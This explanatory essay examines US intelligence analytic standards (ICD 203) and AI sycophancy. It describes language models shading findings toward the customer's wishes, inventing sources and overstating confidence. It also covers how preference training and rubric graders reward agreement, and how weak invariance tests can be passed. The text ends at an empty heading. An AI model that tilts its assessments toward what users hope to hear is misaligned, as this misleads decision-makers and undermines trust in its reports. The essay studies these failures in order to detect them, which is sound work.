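# Intelligence analysis standards and the demand for honest, non-sycophantic AI

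## The US analytic standards and why they were written

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, is the main rule for how analysts in the US intelligence community (IC) reason and write. The IC is the group of government intelligence agencies that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates. The directive requires analysts to stay objective, avoid shaping their conclusions to support any policy, describe their sources and admit their uncertainty. The CIA has begun to use AI for some of this writing, and AI models tend to agree with the person asking, invent references and sound more certain than the evidence justifies. Officials wrote the directive's rules for people after two bad intelligence failures, but models used for this work now need to follow them too.

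### Finished intelligence and its customers

Intelligence agencies collect raw material, such as intercepted phone calls, satellite photographs and reports from recruited agents. Analysts use this material to write finished intelligence, which assesses what is probably happening and what may follow. The official or commander they write for is called the customer. Most finished intelligence is secret, but ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is public. It is intended for policymakers, warfighters and domestic law enforcement, and covers subjects ranging from border security to quantum computing.

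Suppose a commander wants to know whether a neighboring army will cross a border this month. The analyst may have photographs of fuel trucks moving forward, an intercepted order that could belong to an exercise, and a report from an agent with a reason to exaggerate, none of which settles the question. The analyst has to decide how much weight to give each item, what else could explain the trucks, and how likely an attack is, then write an answer the commander can read in two minutes. The commander decides whether to reinforce the border. ODNI's *Objectivity*, an archived statement of the intelligence community's role, says that the community makes no policy recommendations.

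Analysts are still supposed to be useful. Sherman Kent, a wartime intelligence officer who did much to found the profession, defined intelligence as knowledge for the purpose of action. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* uses that definition to argue that even a careful assessment is worthless if it has no link to a decision.

### From two failures to a directive

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, separate agencies held pieces of information about the hijackers and did not put them together. In October 2002, the US intelligence community issued a formal estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived program. In 2004, the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the underlying reporting did not support most of the estimate's key judgments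 and that analysts had not properly explained their uncertainty to policymakers.

September 11 was largely a failure to share information. The Iraq estimate bears more directly on the standards because the analysis itself went wrong. Analysts relied on thin sources, assumed from the start that Iraq must be hiding something, and presented their conclusions confidently. The later directive has a rule against each of these errors.

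In December 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to lead the intelligence community. One provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, gave the director 180 days to put someone in charge of the quality of finished intelligence. That person must ensure that the intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, drawn from all available sources and sound in its tradecraft, meaning the working methods of analysis. They may manage analysis in general but may not help produce any particular assessment, so that they do not review their own work.

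ICD 203 followed on June 21, 2007. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*, this first version called for assessments "not distorted or altered with the intent of supporting or advocating a particular policy". James Clapper, then DNI, signed a rewritten directive in January 2015. In that text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the reference to intent is gone. Judgments "must not be influenced by the force of preference for a particular policy", whether or not anyone meant to help that policy along. I doubt the drafters were thinking about software, but

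 the change matters for a language model, which can drift toward the answer its user hopes for without intending anything at all.

In 2022, Congress amended the underlying law to make the DNI "require" sound tradecraft rather than "encourage" it, and added that the tradecraft must be independent of political considerations. ODNI has since amended the directive to strengthen the position of its ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints, and to make training annual.

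There is no public sign that ICD 203 was replaced in 2025 or 2026. ODNI's own list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes it, and the Federation of American Scientists' list of the same name, with changes as late as March 2025, shows no successor. Agency leaders also still invoke the standards. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products for failing CIA and IC tradecraft standards and for lacking political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House, had selected them from hundreds. The choice of those 19 is open to dispute, but the episode is still evidence that the standards remain the official test.

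### The five standards and the nine rules inside the fifth

The five analytic standards closely follow the wording of the 2004 Act. Objectivity, in ODNI's text, requires analysts to know their own assumptions, use techniques that expose bias, take contrary information seriously and be willing to abandon an earlier judgment when events make it outdated. Independence from political consideration prohibits politicization, which means shaping an intelligence judgment to fit a policy preference instead of the evidence. Analysis must also be timely, reaching customers while they can still act on it. It must draw on all available sources, and analysts should identify important gaps and work with collectors to fill them.

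The fifth standard is that analysis must follow nine tradecraft standards:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments.
3. Keep the underlying intelligence apart from the analyst's assumptions and judgments.
4. Weigh alternative explanations and outcomes.
5. Address what matters to the customer, including the implications.
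6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front.
7. Explain whether a judgment has changed since earlier analysis, and why.
8. Make the most accurate judgment that the information allows.
9. Use maps, charts and images where they convey the point better than text.

The nine rules are mostly worded as what products "should" do, and "must" appears only in the rules on wording likelihood and confidence. Analysts may also adapt the standards to a product's purpose and deadline, so a two-paragraph crisis update does not have to meet them as fully as a long estimate does.

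Under the eighth rule, analysts should not avoid a difficult judgment to reduce the risk of being wrong. A person or an AI model can easily look careful by listing considerations on every side and committing to none. Such a draft would offend no customer, but it would fall short of the standard.

The Cipher Brief reasonably complains that relevance to the decision-maker comes fifth of nine on the list, on the sixth page of an eight-page document, so a reader could take it for a secondary concern. Judging by the text, the order carries no legal weight, but the complaint reflects a real tension between serving customers closely and staying independent of them.

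### Reviews, training and the ombuds

Analysts rarely find out quickly whether they were right, and sometimes never do, so much of the enforcement consists of reviewing how they reached and wrote their judgments. Each agency must run its own program for evaluating products against the standards and report on it to ODNI every year. ODNI also reviews products from across the community. It chooses regions or subjects to focus on each year, gives the agencies rating criteria, reports its findings to Congress and turns good examples into training material. ODNI says its reviewers evaluate hundreds of finished products and its staff interview senior customers.

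The second part of the system is training in the standards, which analysts must complete every year. A provision reproduced in the U.S. Code requires agency heads to certify to Congress whether all their analysts have done so and to explain any shortfall. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a bill the committee proposed in July 2025. It would also have every agency survey its staff annually on analytic objectivity and would add instruction on avoiding political bias.

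The ombuds handles problems that the product reviews miss. An analyst who thinks that a manager has distorted a judgment, or that a product is biased, can ask the ombuds for confidential advice. The ombuds can counsel, arbitrate, make recommendations and open an inquiry, but the directive lists no power to withdraw or rewrite an assessment. Analysts outside ODNI must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those procedures would not keep the matter confidential. The ombuds is a senior executive with no other job in ODNI and operates independently, but reports to the deputy director who also oversees the product reviews.

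This arrangement depends on someone inside the process noticing the pressure and objecting to it. A human analyst whose draft comes back with a stronger conclusion knows that someone changed it. If an AI model produces the stronger conclusion in its first draft, there may be no earlier version to compare it with and nobody with a reason to complain. Product reviews would then have to catch the problem, but reviewers see only some of what the agencies publish.

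The office that runs those reviews has also had a turbulent year. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that the acting DNI had removed roughly 50 staff within days. By October, the head of ODNI's analytic work, Trent Maul, was gaining powers in a reorganization, according to *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (Intelligence Online, 2026). A month later, *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (Intelligence Online, 2026) described a new director, Jay Clayton, struggling to find analysts because the CIA was reluctant to lend them. Critics quoted in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) say the president is dismantling much of what the government built after September 11. The written rules have not changed, but detailed reviews require staff, and it is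 unclear how many ODNI can spare.

### How the standards reach AI

ICD 203 applies to "all IC analytic products", regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. If an analyst pastes a model's paragraph into an assessment, that paragraph has to meet the same standards as the rest.

Avril Haines, then DNI, signed a second directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505, 2025), three days before the Biden administration ended. ODNI later amended it to reflect the new president's executive orders. The directive's section on bias prohibits unlawful discrimination by AI and refers the reader to ICD 203 for analytic bias. A model that slants an assessment toward a policy therefore comes under the same standard as an analyst who does so.

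ICD 505 also requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that their staff can follow the analytic standards, including ICD 206, the companion directive on sourcing. People remain responsible for complying, but the tool has to make compliance possible. On this reading, a summarizer that removes descriptions of sources would fail even if every sentence it produced were true, because the analyst could no longer tell the customer how good the evidence was.

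The directive also holds staff accountable for analysis that uses AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace what a model produces. Agencies must audit their AI, test it for unexpected shifts in performance and have a process for dealing with inaccurate output. Recipients should be told, for instance through a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. The directive largely exempts free public tools that an agency has not modified and uses on ordinary public terms, but an analyst who uses one is still accountable for the finished product under ICD 203.

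ICD 505 takes its risk-management rules from National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance, and ordered intelligence agencies to align their AI policies with the new memorandum. It set deadlines of early September for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and early October for standard testing methods. The clauses that tie AI to ICD 203 do not depend on the rescinded memorandum, so they appear to remain in force, though ODNI could still change them when it updates ICD 505.

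The new memorandum requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it forbids the agencies from using AI to embed ideological bias. It does not mention the analytic standards. The White House defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, so someone else must specify what an analytic tool is required to do. For finished intelligence, ICD 203 is the obvious source of those requirements.

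### What the agencies now use

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave a rare public account of the agency's plans. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported him as saying that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in its history. Little can be concluded from this one milestone, because the article does not give the report's subject or specify how much of it people rewrote. The report may also not have been finished analysis, since intelligence officers also use "report" for a write-up of newly collected information.

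Over the coming years, the CIA plans to put AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts use. These would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, flag trends and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence.

Ellis said that the coworkers would not do analysts' thinking for them. That limit will be hard to maintain, because whoever drafts an assessment's key judgments chooses which finding comes first and how strongly to state it. Key judgments are the few sentences at the top that state the main conclusions, and a busy customer may read nothing else. The analyst can change the draft, but first has to notice that something needs changing, which is harder when the prose already reads well.

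Software is better suited to checking drafts against the standards, at least in part. A program can spot a missing source description or a sentence that confuses likelihood with confidence. It will have a harder time detecting that the evidence supported a less welcome conclusion than the one the draft reached. If the model that checks a draft shares the weaknesses of the model that wrote it, the check is less useful than it appears.

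Ratcliffe has since pressed the CIA to buy technology faster. In a June speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said that buying a new technology used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months and had made nearly 400 in half a year. Ratcliffe promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", but insisted that only people can decide which path to follow. Insurance Journal (2026), reporting on the speech, noted that the June memorandum had not directly settled how much human involvement AI use requires.

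People can fix a tool's errors when they notice them, as they do when it crashes. But if a tool makes assessments slightly more agreeable to their readers, those readers could give it good reviews for a long time.

Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, describes efforts similar to the CIA's at the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's own journal, argues that generative AI has already begun to change how analysts think and decide. If Pfaff is right, keeping a person in charge of the final text is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the tool has also influenced that person.

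### How language models are trained, and three ways they fail

Developers first train a language model on a large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. They then refine it, partly through preference training, which pushes it toward answers that human or AI raters prefer. Neither step directly teaches a model to report only what the evidence supports.

Confabulation, also called hallucination, is when a model presents false content, such as an invented source, as fact. Models tend to predict text that looks right, and a reference can look right even when the document doesn't exist.

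Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated analyst gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about 70 of them occur. A poorly calibrated model may sound certain about things it gets wrong a third of the time.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants, even when that makes the answer less accurate or omits a needed correction. Preference training can encourage it, since raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Of these failures, it is the closest to politicization, but an analyst who slants an assessment usually knows whose policy it helps, while a model may be reacting only to how an official phrased the question.

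## Serving a customer and telling the customer what they want to hear

### Politicization and sycophancy compared

In both politicization and sycophancy, something other than the evidence influences a judgment. The policy preference behind politicization may belong to the customer, a manager or the analyst, while sycophancy always caters to the user. People who use AI in an intelligence agency often work for an official with a policy, so the two overlap considerably. Definitions of politicization differ on whether it must be deliberate.

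Zulauf (2021), writing after three years as ODNI's ombuds, describes three deliberate forms of politicization in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*. Political appointees try to change analysts' conclusions, managers direct analysts toward a conclusion that customers would prefer, or analysts alter their own work to support or oppose a policy. *How Do I Deal With Politicization?*, a chapter in a textbook for analysts, quotes a wider definition by Jack Davis, a former national intelligence officer. Davis also includes conspicuous disregard for sound tradecraft that distorts the product in the same way, even if nobody had a motive. A language model could politicize in Davis's sense, but hardly in Zulauf's. The wording ODNI adopted in 2015 is closer to Davis's definition.

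*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) calls the overlap between the two problems "goal-conditioned analytical sycophancy". A model's findings shift toward an outcome the user wants, even though the user has stated no belief and the evidence is the same. For example, an official might mention hoping to justify a troop withdrawal and ask how strong an insurgency is. The official hasn't claimed that the insurgency is weak, so the model has no false claim to agree with, but it may still conclude that the insurgency is weak. The paper reports that models' findings do shift in this way.

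Sycophancy and politicization can each occur without the other. A model that praises an official's clumsy memo is sycophantic, but it hasn't politicized any intelligence. An analyst who exaggerates a danger to obstruct a policy they dislike is politicizing intelligence in a way that probably annoys the customer.

### How close analysts should stand to policymakers

ICD 203 says that assessments must not be "shaped for, advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". It also tells analysts to apply the standards in a way that suits their customers, and to address "factors affecting opportunities for action". These instructions are compatible if the first is read as forbidding only advocacy, so that analysts may shape a product for its reader but not to argue the reader's case. For example, a paper for a fleet commander can be entirely about ports, but it can't make the ports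 look safer than they are because the commander wants to sail.

Serving customers without telling them what they want to hear is difficult, because an analyst who knows a customer well enough to be useful also knows what the customer hopes to read. Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* traces the argument over this problem to a book by Sherman Kent. Kent wanted analysts to work in a separate organization from policymakers while constantly seeking their guidance, since intelligence "cannot serve if it does not know the doer's mind". He conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. Even so, he thought that if analysts worked directly for policy officials, good administration could fix most of the problems but could not stop analysts from skewing their work to fit the boss's wishes.

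Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly managed intelligence analysts, reviewed the book and thought Kent had misunderstood the job. Kendall complained that intelligence officers treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine that they only had to read. Leaders wanted to influence events, so a forecast that Charles de Gaulle would take power in six months was less useful to them than an account of what would decide the matter and how outsiders could affect it. Kendall had a point, but analysts who work this way start from what the official is trying to achieve, which brings them closer to the danger that worried Kent.

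Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, moved the agency toward Kendall's position. He wanted analysts "down in the trenches with the policymakers" and every assessment to spell out what it meant for US policy. Davis, who taught experienced analysts at the time, recalls that they regularly cited Kent to resist this approach. In 1991, several CIA analysts accused Gates of stifling dissent and distorting estimates (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Gates denied the accusations in detail but acknowledged that the perception was real in some areas. The next year, as the agency's director, he told the staff in *Guarding Against Politicization* (Gates, 1992) that even the possibility of tainted work was deeply troubling. According to *On the Politicization of Intelligence* (Tomes, 2015), Gates distinguished in the speech between work that highlights analytic insight and work that panders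 to its readers.

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, accepts more closeness between analysts and policymakers than Kent did. According to a 2007 review of his *Enemies of Intelligence* in The American Interest, Betts worries more about officials ignoring intelligence than misusing it. Analysts suffered far more for seeming to join the policy team than for writing papers that answered questions no one had asked. He quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's observation that it is "easy to keep intelligence pure when it is irrelevant". Betts therefore defends a benign kind of politicization, in which analysts address the questions politicians are debating but never let policy preferences determine their judgments.

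Betts's rule lets the customer choose the question but not the answer. This is probably the most workable reading of ICD 203, although it helps less when the question presupposes an answer.

Language models make Kent's problem worse in one respect. Kent could put analysts in a different building from the people they served, but an analyst who wants a relevant draft from a model has to tell it who will read the draft, what decision is coming and perhaps what the reader said about the previous draft. Those details also reveal what the reader hopes for.

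### Orders, self-censorship and selective requests

In Baghdad in March 2005, a general sat down at a junior analyst's laptop and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. The general was due to speak to the president within the hour and told the analyst to print the new version. The analyst, Julia Curlee, tells the story in *What They Want to Hear*. Curlee (2026) thinks such direct manipulation is the easiest form of politicization to recognize and perhaps the rarest. It also often fails, according to *The Perils of Politicization* (2010) by Paul Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA. Pillar found that crude pressure offends analysts' professional pride, and that they know any fair observer would take their side.

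According to Pillar, most politicization happens without anyone ordering it. Intelligence officers learn what policymakers want from meetings, reactions to earlier papers and public speeches. Their judgments are usually matters of degree, such as how fast an army is growing, so they are easy to shade. The evidence is also often so balanced that a slight bias can decide the conclusion. In August 1964, analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide whether unclear intercepted messages showed a second North Vietnamese attack on US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. An agency historian later called the question an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration wanted there to have been an attack, and the analysts concluded that there had been one. Later research suggests they were wrong.

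Self-censorship is harder to see. The textbook chapter calls it the most pernicious form of politicization and probably the most widespread. Analysts sugarcoat bad news, or they don't write a paper at all because the customer would dismiss it. Managers contribute when they ask tougher questions about unwelcome drafts than about welcome ones. Over time analysts learn which drafts get through, and an agency's output can become heavily slanted even if every sentence in it is true.

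Customers can also bias analysis through what they ask and how they word it. Before the Iraq war, the Bush administration repeatedly asked for any links between Iraq and al-Qaida. Analysts could answer each request honestly, and the number of answers would still suggest that there must be something to find. Officials also kept asking where Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were, which assumed that the weapons existed. The textbook chapter notes that many intelligence professionals thought the better question was what state the weapons programs were in.

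A presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure concluded that analysts had changed no judgments in response to political pressure. This finding is compatible with Pillar's account of politicization, in which analysts adjust their work without anyone pressing them to. Some people nonetheless take the finding to mean that there was no politicization.

### Reversing what the customer wants

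Pillar says that very few cases of politicization can be proved, because nobody can show what an intelligence service would have said in a different policy environment. An analyst can't forget the first version of a paper and write it again for a president with the opposite aims. The textbook chapter offers a rough substitute called a client check. Under this check, analysts who would be reluctant to send the State Department the answer they wrote for the Defense Department should rewrite it.

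With a language model, a tester can come much closer to the real experiment. The tester opens two fresh sessions with the same model and supplies the same question and evidence. In one session the customer hopes for a yes, and in the other for a no. Write Q for the question, E for the evidence, w for what the customer wants and J for the judgment. The model passes if

J(Q, E, w) = J(Q, E, w′)

for any two wishes w and w′. A model's answers vary from run to run, so in practice the tester compares the spread of answers over many runs. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) bases its measure of sycophancy on the same reasoning. To call a model sycophantic, it argues, is to make a causal claim: given the same content, the model would have answered differently if the user had taken the other side.

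The commander from the previous section wants to know whether a neighboring army will attack this month. Suppose a model puts the chance at 70 percent when the commander hopes to justify reinforcements and at 40 percent when the commander hopes to send troops home. The evidence from the fuel trucks is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the 30-point gap. If the model gives 45 percent when nobody mentions a wish, the tester also learns that the hope for reinforcements moved the estimate by 25 points, while the hope of sending troops home moved it by only 5.

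Testing whether a model gives every customer the same estimate is useful, but a model can pass and still be a bad analyst. If the evidence supports 45 percent and the model gives everyone an estimate of 70 percent, it passes. Its training data might overstate the threat, or its developer might have given it a political slant. Pillar counts popular assumptions and analysts' private opinions as sources of politicization, and this test would detect neither.

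A model that ignores the evidence also passes. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore pairs a version of the invariance condition with a second requirement, which in the notation above is

J(Q, E, w) ≠ J(Q, E′, w)

where E′ is evidence for the opposite conclusion. This rules out a model that never moves. It is still a weak requirement, since a model that went from 45 to 46 percent would satisfy it, and so would one that moved in the wrong direction. Someone still has to check the answers against what happened.

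The tester also has to decide what J includes. If J is only the percentage, the model can still pass while pleasing the customer through the order of its paragraphs or what it leaves out. An honest model would fail if J were the whole text, because papers for different readers should differ. A sensible compromise is to require the same likelihood, confidence and important contrary evidence in both versions, and let the length, format and background vary.

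Sometimes the customer's wish is evidence. Suppose an official asks whether an ally will keep its troops in a joint mission. The ally's decision depends partly on whether the United States stays, so learning that the official wants the United States to leave should change the estimate. Testing for sycophancy here requires stating US policy separately and keeping it fixed while changing only what the official hopes to hear.

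Two other problems are harder to fix. A model trained on years of news has learned a good deal about what a president wants, and changing a sentence in the prompt doesn't remove that knowledge. And if the model searches for its own evidence, E is no longer fixed. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which search systems favored material that matched the perspective of the query. A tester would have to compare what the model found in each session as well as what it concluded.

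### How researchers define sycophancy in AI

Researchers roughly agree on what sycophancy is but disagree about which behaviors to include. *Pander Score* (2026) sets aside praise and emotional support to study what it calls pandering, in which a model shifts its support for a factual claim toward the user's apparent stance more than any new evidence from the user justifies. ELEPHANT, a test that *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) uses, measures social sycophancy, in which a model works too hard to protect the user's self-image. *Pander Score*'s narrower definition is more useful for intelligence work, though an official whose plan is failing might also benefit from a model that passes ELEPHANT.

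In May 2026, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, proposed a rule with three conditions, all of which a response must meet to count as sycophantic:

1. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference, a leading question or a claim to expertise.
2. The model shifts toward that cue, whether by agreeing, by building on a doubtful premise or by leaving out a correction.
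3. The shift damages the answer's epistemic integrity, meaning its grounding in evidence, its calibration, its independence or its coverage of relevant alternatives.

The third condition allows ordinary courtesy, so a model may use a warmer tone with a worried user without breaking the rule. A strict version of the reversal test would record a difference between the two answers but wouldn't show whether the difference mattered. The rule also covers responses that contain no factual error, which makes it suitable for intelligence questions whose answers may stay unknown for years.

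The weak point of Li and colleagues' rule is its second condition, that the model shifted its answer. Someone reading a single conversation can see that the model agreed with the user, but they have to guess what it would have said otherwise. The reversal test supplies that comparison, so the rule and the test work better together. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 examples, in what they describe as a pilot.

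*Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) separates changes in a report's factual claims from changes in its tone alone. This is sensible for measurement, but an intelligence agency can't treat changes in tone as harmless. Betts thought the 2002 Iraq estimate reached the proper conclusion from the evidence then available, and that its real failing was sounding much too certain.

Batzner and colleagues object to the word "sycophancy" itself. It implies a person who flatters for gain, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive a model's behavior. They suggest plainer terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies without human judges. Motive matters little under ICD 203, which has not depended on intent since 2015. Perception matters more, because under the directive the customer should receive the message the analyst meant to send. Software can count the sentences that differ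 between two drafts, but someone has to test the drafts on readers to find out whether they would leave a commander with different impressions.

### Hard cases

An official may openly ask for a one-sided brief, such as the best case that a ceasefire will hold, perhaps to prepare for a debate. A model that writes it is following an instruction, and its own estimate need not change. A tester can check this by asking for the estimate afterwards. If the model put the ceasefire's chances at 30 percent before writing the brief, it should still give that figure. Under ICD 203, the brief can't go out as a finished assessment because it is advocacy. The practical danger is that someone copies part of it into another document without the label that identifies it as advocacy.

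A report can be accurate and still omit the unwelcome fact. During the Vietnam War, the military command wanted the estimate of enemy strength to stay below a certain figure. The eventual compromise defined the total to exclude certain militias, although intelligence officers had thought they belonged in it. The footnotes and back pages gave a fuller picture. Every short report leaves things out, so omission alone proves little. Better tests are whether the missing fact would change the customer's view and whether the author would have included it had it been good news. Under the rule that Li and colleagues propose, an omission is sycophantic if it tilts toward the user's cue and leaves the user worse informed, even if each sentence is accurate.

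ICD 203 calls for analysts to revise their judgments and to explain how "new information or different reasoning" led them there. A customer who says "I spoke to their foreign minister this morning" has supplied new information, but "I'm certain you're wrong" adds very little. The distinction isn't always clear, because an experienced official's opinion has some value as evidence. In the early 1960s John McCone, then head of the CIA, sent back a pessimistic draft on Vietnam and told the analysts to heed more optimistic officials, who did know the country. The analysts revised the estimate, but events proved the first draft right, and McCone apologized.

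*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves. Models are supposed to revise their answers as new material arrives, and the paper warns that suppressing sycophancy could make them less responsive to context altogether. ICD 203's requirement that analysts explain changes to their judgments is a practical safeguard. If the only honest explanation for a change is that the customer disagreed, the analyst should probably restore the original judgment.

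Sometimes a customer hopes to hear that a policy is working, and it is. A model that says so is sycophantic only if it would have said something else to a customer who hoped to hear the opposite, so graders who merely count agreement will misjudge it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) has graders record whether each user claim is valid, so that they can separate deserved agreement from agreement where the model should have corrected the user. A judgment can also be both correct and sycophantic. If there had been a second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, the analysts would have been right, but their judgment might still have followed the administration's wishes. Given how managers treat welcome drafts, it is reasonable to check good news a little harder than feels necessary.

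A developer could try to prevent flattery by training a model to push back. If the model then disagrees with whatever the customer wants to hear, its judgment still depends on the customer, and it fails the reversal test as badly as a flatterer. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that steering a model away from sycophancy also made it agree less often with correct statements. Steinberg reports that policymakers see human analysts in a similar way, as cautioners or even naysayers. Policymakers learn to discount a source that always objects, even when its warnings are right. Bad news can also be welcome, since a commander who wants more troops may hope for an alarming assessment.

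### From a person with a career to a model without one

Agencies can pressure analysts in many ways. Zulauf mentions assignments, travel and performance evaluations. Pillar adds praise, since a compliment from a senior policymaker is among the best things that can happen to an intelligence officer, and compliments tend to go to papers that support current policy. The usual protections weaken these incentives. Betts, in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, points out that CIA analysts traditionally risked little by displeasing policymakers because their agency doesn't belong to a policy department, though Betts thinks this independence has now disappeared.

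Preference training can teach a model to tell customers what they want to hear, as a human analyst might, even though the model has no promotion to lose. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that a model trained for approval gradually acquires agreeableness as a goal of its own. Whether or not "goal" is the right word, training has shaped the model before the customer types anything, so promising it that nobody will punish it for candor would not address the cause.

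Some of what experienced officers know about people does apply to AI models. Pillar describes analysts who resist a blatant order but adjust to a preference that nobody has stated. *Intelligence Without Integrity* describes a model that could behave similarly, holding its position when a user states a false belief but shifting its conclusions when the user only mentions a goal. An agency that tests a model only with rude users who insist on wrong answers could therefore be wrongly reassured. Pillar also thinks many analysts don't notice their own adjustments, so asking a model whether the customer influenced it is unlikely to be a reliable check either.

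Analysts' professional identity doesn't carry over to AI models so easily. Pillar thinks analysts rarely slant work to suit their own politics because objectivity is part of their self-respect. Developers can train a model to describe itself as objective, but that description is no evidence that its estimates stay the same when the customer's wishes change. An agency also employs many analysts, who yield to customers' wishes to different degrees and can argue with one another. If they all draft with the same model, they may all start from the same slant.

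An agency could also accidentally give the model an incentive to please customers, similar to an analyst's career incentives, if it asks customers to rate AI-assisted papers and uses the ratings to tune the next version. Customers will rate some papers highly because they were clear and timely, and others because they were welcome, and training on the ratings would reward both alike. This is the channel Pillar describes, except that customers' praise would change the model directly. Ratings are still worth collecting because they are one of the few ways to learn whether a paper was relevant, but it would be safer to use them to decide which questions to answer than to score the answers.

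## Experiments on whether models bend findings toward a wished-for answer

### How training can reward agreement

An agency that tuned a model on its customers' ratings would be copying what AI developers already do with ratings from the public. In preference training, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer builds a reward model, a program that gives each answer A a score r(A). The scores have to predict which answer raters will pick:

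P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73 percent. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The formula has no term for why a rater preferred an answer. Suppose raters pick the more agreeable of two equally good answers 56 percent of the time. Agreement then adds about 0.24 points to an answer's score. Few raters would notice such a slight preference in themselves, but training pushes the model toward the higher-scoring answer rather than reproducing the 56–44 split. Between two equally good answers, the agreeable one always scores higher. It can score higher even when it is less accurate, as long as the lost accuracy lowers the score by less than 0.24 points. The penalty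 for drifting reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

Those figures are close to an early measurement. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined roughly 15,000 comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being selected by about 6 percent, according to the summary in *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025). Optimizing harder against the learned preferences strengthened the tendency.

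In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy.

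Human raters may be less to blame than this history suggests. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta graded the answers in three collections of human comparisons for agreeableness. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries to study how values differ. The gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

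But the averages hide a large disagreement. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. An official rating a paper about their own policy is more like the Chatbot Arena voters. The Meta researchers trained no models on these human ratings, so the weak average gaps don't show that the ratings are harmless, because even a weak preference for agreeable answers is enough for training to reinforce them.

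Developers increasingly replace human raters with AI graders that follow a written rubric, and the rubric can reintroduce sycophancy. The Meta researchers had a Claude model write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the rubric for social harmony, graders were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model against each rubric, and against an opposite rubric that suppressed the same value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for the models trained to suppress them. After ten steps, the gap had been a third of a percentage point.

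The three-point effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random gave mixed results. Still, responsiveness was among the values with the largest gaps, and an agency that turned ICD 203's rule about customer relevance into a grading rubric could easily write a similar value.

### The hospital experiment

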